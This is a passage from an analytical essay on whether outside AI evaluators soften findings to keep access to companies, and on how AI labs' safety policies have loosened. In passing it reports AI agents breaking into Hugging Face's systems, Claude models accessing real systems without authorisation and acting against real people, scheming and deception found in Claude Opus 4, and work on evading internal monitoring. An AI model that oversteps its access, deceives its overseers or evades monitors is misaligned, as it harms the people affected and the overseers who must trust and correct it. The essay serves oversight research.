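| A scandal | 60 | 40% | 40 | Yes |

With these numbers, an evaluator would disclose a scandal but leave out a merely awkward sentence. Its reports could therefore be a little too kind even if it had an honourable record on scandals.

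Leaving out a criticism to protect future access may be the right decision if that access is valuable enough to the public. But the evaluator's staff have to estimate that value, and their own salaries and reputations also depend on access. Suppose access is worth 100 points to the public and a criticism is worth 15. The evaluator should then drop the criticism only if publishing it adds more than a 15% risk of losing access. If self-interest leads staff to value access at 150 points, they will drop the criticism when the added risk is above 10%. Readers lose something in either case, because they can't tell whether a report has been softened.

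### Reporters and their sources

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which holds that journalists tend to keep the opinions in their coverage within the range they hear from officials. He examined four years of New York Times coverage of US policy toward Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration was backing the contra rebels. Critical opinions appeared in the paper while Congress was fighting the policy and became much scarcer once opposition in Congress gave way. Reporters who rely on officials for news have a reason to stay within the range of official opinion. They may also simply think that a dispute among elected politicians is the news.

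In May 2004 the editors of the New York Times published a review of the paper's reporting on Iraq before and after the invasion. They found coverage that "was not as rigorous as it should have been", especially about banned weapons. Several stories relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted their government overthrown, and American officials who favoured an invasion often confirmed the exiles' claims. The editors thought some colleagues had perhaps been too keen to get scoops into the paper.

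They didn't write that anyone had feared losing access. Daniel Okrent, the paper's public editor, came closer a few days later when he listed the coddling of sources among the causes. A reporter who challenges a source too hard may lose the next scoop to a rival. Reporters at the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain, relied more on lower-ranking officials and were far more sceptical about the same weapons. They had less access to lose, though they may also have been better reporters.

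### Analysts and company managers

Stock analysts are easier to study, because they rate companies on a fixed scale and anyone can later check their earnings forecasts. In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, Chen and Matsumoto (2006) tested whether managers gave more private information to analysts who recommended their shares. They couldn't listen to the conversations, so they measured how accurate each analyst's forecasts were, relative to other analysts' forecasts, before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. If an analyst's forecasts suddenly improve, the analyst has probably received private information.

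Chen and Matsumoto studied roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts who upgraded a company improved more in accuracy than those who downgraded it. In October 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure banned companies from giving important information only to selected analysts, and they found no significant gap after that. The later period lasted less than two years, so they could have missed a small gap.

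Matsumoto said managers could punish an analyst by cancelling meetings, not returning phone calls or refusing to answer questions. She added that analysts who expected this might be less inclined to issue a negative report in the first place. The study couldn't measure that effect because there was no data on reports that were never written.

The rule also left managers free to choose whose questions they took in public. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts of calls held after the rule took effect. The more favourable an analyst's current recommendation, the more likely that analyst was to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company lost access to its managers, but only if they weren't prestigious. In the model's terms, a downgrade adds less to a prestigious analyst's chance of being excluded, perhaps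 because people would notice the exclusion. However, transcripts don't show who was waiting to speak, so part of the pattern may be that analysts with favourable recommendations tried harder to ask questions.

*Playing Favorites*, a later study, confirmed the pattern Mayew found and extended it to other countries. In one example of the pattern, from April 2007, the maker of Bubble Wrap let only a few of the 11 analysts who covered it take part in its earnings call. Companies that called mostly on optimistic analysts tended to perform worse afterwards, which suggests that some of them had bad news to hide.

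Private contact with managers also remained valuable after the rule. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) found in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* that brokers who hosted investor conferences with a company's managers still issued more accurate forecasts than other brokers.

An AI evaluator is in some ways worse off than these analysts. An analyst whom managers stop talking to can still read the company's accounts, but an evaluator can't run an unreleased model without the company's permission. But while companies have dozens of analysts to choose from, there are very few competent evaluators, so an AI company that drops one may struggle to find another that the public trusts.

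### The terms evaluators work under

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

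Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. Their seven questions didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later, so Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a review of a single week. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, but couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

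METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. In return, METR could describe the terms of the work and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from redactions noted in the text.

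The investigators also admitted that they knew their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Their concern is close to the calculation in the model, except that it was about access for all outside investigators, not only METR.

A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, argued that nobody should call it independent. OpenAI could have ended the arrangement, stopped the free credits or declined to invite anyone next time. Another commenter also found the limits surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate. Both are right, and the second point slightly strengthens the first, because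 the extra visits also required OpenAI's permission.

In September the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman asking whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. He noted that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. The website was public, so those researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission to read it. Blumenthal called the METR and Redwood work an audit, a word METR has tried to avoid. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

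Anthropic offered METR better terms that autumn for an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had accessed real systems without authorisation. According to Anthropic (2026), METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic may have wanted to look better than OpenAI, in which case competition between the companies helped METR.

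METR's staff also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with animal codenames for unreleased models. Staff may comment on a company using only public information and should avoid sweeping statements about it. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something counts as a possible slip, because it narrows down what METR does have. Companies could hardly share unreleased models on looser terms, but these terms prevent staff from using confidential information to correct a misleading public claim unless the company agrees to publish that information. Outsiders may also never learn which company refused METR access.

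The access that AI companies give outside evaluators can vary a lot. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it couldn't read the model's full reasoning. In a joint study with OpenAI the following year, it could read the reasoning of a later model, o3. The closer collaboration gave Apollo better evidence, but it also meant Apollo had more access to lose.

Government institutes also need permission to get deep access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off some of the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. AISI describes this as a privilege of being a trusted testing partner. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, along with the reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses. The American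 institute, CAISI, found two in ChatGPT Agent and could exploit them about half the time. OpenAI fixed those two within one business day.

This access is limited. The Star reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how companies train their models, though AISI's *About* page mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy makes sense for information such as a recipe for anthrax, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether AISI withholds embarrassing results for reasons other than security.

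### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath test shows what can happen when an organisation accepts a company's terms on publicity. Epoch AI announced the test, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding the same day, in a revised version of its paper.

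It then emerged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

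For several weeks, readers took FrontierMath for an independent test and had no way of knowing that they should question this. None of this proves that OpenAI cheated, or that Epoch AI changed its views to suit a customer. In April 2025 Epoch AI ran the test on the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. It pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch AI had been too deferential when it signed the contract, but it was still willing to publish a score its funder can't have liked.

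### When dependent evaluators publish bad news

Stronger examples date from 2026. During an AISI test in July, a Claude model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Within weeks, AISI named the model and its maker in its *Incident Report* (2026) and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its decision to allow internet access. On October 23 AISI published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model had behaved that way and again reflected badly on it. Between the two reports, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

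Anthropic's public response to the first report was friendly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as looking forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more". If AISI feared losing access, it may have overestimated the risk.

AISI is unusually hard for a company to drop, though. It has £66 million a year of public money and the backing of the prime minister's office, so shutting it out would antagonize the British government. CAISI, by contrast, will receive only about $10 million this year. The July incident was also hard to keep quiet, because members of the public had dealt with the agent and AISI had to ask GitHub, the website where much of it happened, to help clean up. The model predicts that an evaluator will publish something this serious, so AISI's wording of an ordinary disappointing result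 would be more telling.

AISI also planned to have METR review the incident independently. METR lists AISI among its funders and partners, so it would be reviewing an organization it depends on to some degree.

METR has a longer record of ordinary criticism. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and uncovered several new weaknesses in March 2026. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release that September. A similar exercise with Redwood at OpenAI also found weaknesses, and METR published the results in October.

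These cases are good evidence that companies tolerate criticism of things they can fix. A company that repairs a flaw can even advertise the repair. Advice not to release a model is a harder test of that tolerance, and there is at least one example. In 2025 Apollo found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it recommended against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice alongside it.

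The record is still a biased sample, because an evaluator that loses access has less to publish. But it rules out the strongest form of the charge, that evaluators who depend on companies never publish anything that harms those companies.

### Reducing the dependence

A legal right of access would do the most to reduce the added chance of exclusion. Two experts told Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Blumenthal's bill would require independent audits. California has already passed two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

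Another bill in Congress would require outside verification of the most powerful models. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, licensed private verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. The article supports the bill partly because METR, Apollo and similar groups now depend on whatever access they can negotiate. But if companies could choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers would have a new reason to please them, much like the auditors described earlier.

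The experience of stock analysts suggests that lawmakers should also specify what access companies must give. Regulation Fair Disclosure seems to have stopped managers from passing private information to favoured analysts, but managers still favoured those analysts in conference calls. An AI company with a legal duty to admit evaluators could still answer their questions slowly or give them too little time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has listed what a proper investigation needs, including the ability to run the models, full transcripts and interviews with staff. A law could require companies to provide at least what is on that list.

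Companies could also commit to giving access without being required to by law. A commenter under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The same commenter recalled that keeping a model running for METR took a lot of engineering work while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. Because of that work, a refusal isn't always meant to punish the evaluator, and a fixed rule would make it easier to tell when it is.

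Having several evaluators could help if a company gives them all access at once, but it could hurt if the company picks only one. When three groups test the same model, one that leaves out a flaw risks embarrassment if another reports it, and the company gains little by excluding only one of them. When the groups compete to be picked, each has a reason to be the easiest to work with.

Publication terms are probably the easiest thing to fix. Before the work starts, the parties can agree on what the company may remove, such as trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and on who settles disputes. The company then can't bargain over a finding after seeing it. METR's agreement with OpenAI guaranteed METR's right to describe the terms, but it let OpenAI remove any non-public information, which covers almost everything an insider is there to find out. A public register of evaluators'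 access requests and what each evaluator got would also help, because evaluators could then reveal a refusal without breaking a confidence.

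## Gradual loosening of safety standards

An outside evaluator can report whether a company has kept to its safety standards, but the company can usually change the standards. If it loosens them a little at a time, insiders may find each change reasonable and end up defending practices they would have rejected when they joined.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), a study of NASA first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how safety standards can gradually loosen. She called the process normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

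### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold weather had stiffened them.

The joint's designers had expected hot gas never to damage the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away part of one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed the heat-resistant putty that shielded the ring and tried to correct the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.

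The engineers based that judgment on calculations. When more rings came back damaged in 1984, tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material than any had lost in flight and still seal. Each joint also had a backup ring. The engineers therefore adopted a new standard that allowed some erosion within that margin. In 1985 a flight returned with one ring burned through and its backup damaged, and they again found reasons to keep flying.

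Vaughan found the same five steps each time: a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In each review, engineers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design, so NASA didn't notice how much its idea of a normal joint had changed.

The night before the Challenger launch was forecast to be below freezing. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a much warmer flight, and that the engineers had no firm figures for how cold affected the seal. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers, and returned to recommend launching. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance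 (Challenger)* describes how "a no-go below 53°F" turned into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

Vaughan's reading of the records, as summarised in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, was that nobody broke the rules and that the decision came from people conforming to their organisation's norms. Many others had concluded that managers under schedule pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's phrase for the whole process, "an incremental descent into poor judgment". In NASA's engineering culture, concerns had to be backed by numbers, and the engineers had too few to support their well-founded worry. The burden of proof fell on them instead of on the launch's supporters, who should have had to show that it was safe.

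Vaughan chose a case that she knew had ended badly. Engineers in every complex industry reclassify odd results as acceptable, often correctly, and the correct decisions rarely get a book-length study. Her study shows that careful people who follow the rules can drift into danger, but not how often they do.

### How small changes add up

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain where the pressure to loosen safety standards comes from in a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured people at work moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes broke, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third there is an accident. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, staff find easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second, and both changes move the work closer to an accident.

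People can feel the cost and workload boundaries every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until they cross it. Layers of protection make it harder to see, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. At an AI company, a late release loses money, and an overworked testing team may be glad to drop a test that has never found anything.

Suppose a company starts with 30 days of safety testing before each release. Reviewers compare each new schedule with the last one and reject any change larger than d, which is 3 days. After n accepted changes, the standard can have moved by as much as

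n × d

After eight releases, the cuts total 24 days, leaving 6 of the original 30 days of testing. The reviewers would have rejected this reduction if someone had proposed it all at once.

Some changes may tighten the standard. If a fraction p of the changes loosen it and the rest tighten it by the same amount, the expected movement is

n × d × (2p − 1)

When p is one half, the changes cancel out on average. When p is three quarters, eight changes move the standard by an expected 12 days. So Rasmussen's pressures can cause a large shift even if some changes go the other way.

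The remedy is to also compare each proposed cut with the original standard. If reviewers also demanded a full justification once cuts totaled more than 6 days, the third cut would trigger it. The comparison only shows how far the standard has moved, so reviewers would still have to judge whether the change was justified. They might approve the cut, because the original 30 days could have been a bad guess.

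### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good candidate for this comparison because the company publishes the old versions. The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves.

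| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Pause training of more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances so that the company could afford one | Tell internal stakeholders that one could happen | No equivalent promise |
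| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A possible reason to lower safeguards | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| The next safety level | Define its tests before training models at the current level | Promise withdrawn | No fixed lists of future safeguards |

Anthropic loosened its clause about rivals in two steps. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, but it allowed an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) justifies this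 on the grounds that the company would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Several smaller changes look more like the step model. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. The company had also promised a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this buffer. The next version replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

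Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had made teams rush, and that nobody yet knew how to measure the buffer reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself. But in each case it fell short of a rule and then relaxed it, as NASA had done with the O-rings. Anthropic didn't explain why it dropped the promise about finances, and the policy's list of changes doesn't include the removal.

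In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. The same revision also added thresholds for more dangerous models. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from guarding against highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, including any employee who could request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a public model than by using a stolen one.

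Later that month the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique written at the time, shows how this looked to some outsiders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the security standard had required. Some thought it meant protecting against even technical staff with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

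### The February 2026 revision

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic once called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. The 2024 version still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the unilateral commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting its own future standards alone. The strictest security level in a RAND report, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

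The revision also raised a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

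Critics objected most to the loss of the pause. Zvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic also cited the change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* relays a warning from METR's Chris Painter about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a clear limit can keep finding reasons to go a little further.

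Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, and thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They came to view it more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They noted that the company hadn't lowered any existing safeguard.

Anthropic tightened several requirements at the same time. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally. It must also publish a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. If a rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

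The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tightened some requirements and loosened others. The company must now disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report. But it now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because of the report's sensitivity and the company's growth. Anthropic also clarified that a model wouldn't cross the research threshold by greatly speeding up AI progress if other factors were slowing progress by as much. It explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had struggled to define.

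### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the original version, OpenAI scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas and could release only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The new version kept two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI described this as a simplification.

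OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a potential source of catastrophe, and said it would address that risk through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given further training for a particular use). But OpenAI also began tracking AI's ability to improve itself and started research on whether models might hide their abilities during tests. A few months later it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the product had reached that threshold.

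The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics saw this as inviting a race to the bottom. The conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's footnote from six months earlier, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

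Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger security or limits on release. In the first version, the company said it would pause development or release, or take other measures, if a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made the same argument for its own revision a year later.

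The February version also introduced measures against models that might deceive their operators. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list five months earlier.

### Drift, learning or competition

Normalization of deviance explains the February 2026 revision poorly. The engineers Vaughan studied didn't realise how far their standard had moved, but Anthropic announced a comprehensive rewrite, named the promise it was dropping and explained why. The way it applied ASL-3 is also evidence against gradual drift. According to Karnofsky, the company introduced those protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.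 NASA had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to launch.

The smaller changes of 2024 and 2025 fit the theory better. Each had a technical reason, and most relaxed a rule shortly after the company had failed to meet it or shortly before it would have become expensive to follow. But there are only a handful of these changes, and new rules often need such corrections.

Karnofsky says the February rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The old policy helped where its goals were ambitious but achievable, and he doubts that Anthropic would have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons without something like it. But he could see no way to meet its later requirements within about two years without something like a pause, possibly for years. He thinks these requirements gave teams a reason to pursue unrealistic projects and to avoid admitting that a model had become dangerous.

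There is evidence that he didn't invent this view to justify the change. He started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is unlikely to have been the original cause. METR's 2023 proposal for such policies, which he had helped develop, already contained an escape clause in case less careful developers raced ahead. Anthropic's first version was stricter than the proposal, so the later versions moved back toward it in this respect.

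Even so, much of what Anthropic learned was that keeping its promise would be expensive and that others wouldn't join in. It had not learned that powerful models were safer than it had thought. A company could replace a badly designed pause rule with a better one, with a more achievable trigger or a fixed length. Karnofsky considered this but had very little confidence that he could specify the right circumstances in advance.

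The company first cites competition to explain the change. The introduction to the new policy describes it as "driven by a collective action problem", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The three companies all added or widened clauses about rivals in the roughly six months between October 2024 and April 2025. Three separate workplaces are very unlikely to have drifted into the same change so quickly by chance, though they may have borrowed the idea from METR or from each other.

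Loosening a safety standard because of competition can be a sound decision, but it can also be financially convenient, and people with shares in the company had reason to find the argument for it persuasive. The policy's history doesn't show which explanation is right, because the company would have published much the same text in either case.

Some critics think Anthropic did not drift, because its founders favoured fast development from the start. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Dario Amodei, while at OpenAI, argued for scaling up its language models as fast as possible and delaying their release. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer at once, though some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. On this view, the 2023 policy was the exception, and in 2026 the company returned to its founders' real strategy.

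This would explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it could ever slow the company down. It fits less well with the effort Anthropic put into its ASL-3 safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate customers. People can also want to build models quickly and sincerely plan to stop if they become too dangerous. If the critics are right, the founders weren't captured, but their employees might have been. Someone who joined in 2023 because the company had promised to pause, and who now defends the new policy, should be able to say which argument changed their mind.

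### Norms inside teams

Published policies are poor evidence of what people do at work. Google's safety framework was getting more detailed when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but it didn't publish any safety documentation for the model until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international pledge, though the company said it was keeping its commitments.

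Karnofsky again gives the best inside account. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because a different finding could have forced the company to slow down. He doesn't think this led anyone to make an unreasonable decision. NASA's engineers would have said the same in 1985, so his confidence is weak evidence, but his description of the pressure is valuable because it was awkward for his employer. He hopes that removing that penalty will make it easier to be honest about risk. It could, but a report that a model is dangerous will also have less effect on what the company does next.

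He also describes a habit that works against drift. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a long report explaining why its new safeguards were adequate. When colleagues later proposed weakening one, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is the comparison with an earlier standard that the step model describes, and nobody seems to have designed it.

When OpenAI set up Leike and Sutskever's safety team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when the two men left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. In October 2024, OpenAI closed a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it closed another devoted to the company's mission.

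OpenAI generally said that it was moving the work into other parts of the company. That could give safety researchers more influence over products, since they would work alongside the people who build them. But researchers spread among product teams no longer belong to a group with its own strong norms, and belonging to such a group seemed to protect the auditors from bias. OpenAI strengthened one check in September 2024, when it turned its safety committee into an independent board committee with the power to delay releases.

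All of this evidence is far weaker than Vaughan's. After the disaster, investigators collected NASA's memos, test results and review documents and took testimony from the people involved, so she could trace years of decisions about the same joint. No outsider has comparable records from an AI company. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that once its models reach the research threshold, it will keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. With access to those logs, an investigator could list every worrying test result, see how reviewers explained it, and check whether the same result would have stopped a release two years earlier.

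## Moves between companies and government oversight bodies

A government institute is one of the few outsiders that might one day gain access to such logs. But institutes recruit many of their experts from AI companies, and the companies can hire them back. Researchers have studied this movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, known as the revolving door, among patent examiners, financial regulators and credit analysts.

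The prospect of a company job could make an official either more lenient or tougher. Under what economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis, companies hire officials to return favours or to use their contacts, which gives officials a reason to go easy on a possible employer. Under the human-capital hypothesis, companies hire for skill, which gives officials a reason to be tough, because finding a flaw that everyone else missed shows how good a tester is.

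An official who used to work at an AI company may have nothing more to gain from it, but she may still think the way it taught her to, or feel loyal to people there. She also knows the company's weak points, which could make her a better overseer than someone who has never worked in the industry.

### Future employers

The strongest evidence of favours comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the American examiners who decided them, and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each narrow technical field, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

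Overall, 63% of patent applications succeeded. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The patents they granted to these firms received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents than other patents did, which suggests that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

Examiners' leniency towards firms that later hired them averaged 16 points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years. Admiration for a firm could explain why an examiner both approved its applications and went to work there, but there is no obvious reason why admiration should follow the job market. Tabakovic and Wollmann wrote in a 2018 column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, that the leniency disappeared in slumps, but in their 2024 revision they find only that it shrank. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near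 their old universities, where they tended to find jobs, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job, which requires no secret deal. She may not know which firm will hire her. This could explain why examiners were also about 5 points more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district.

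Evidence on credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay, gives some support to both hypotheses. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. It found no inflation for the other firms those analysts rated.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at prestigious investment banks, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of getting such a job improved. However, analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to end up at that bank. The hope of a bank job seems to have improved analysts' work overall, but not their judgment of the bank they wanted to join,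 which became worse.

Patent examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the applicant was a likely employer.

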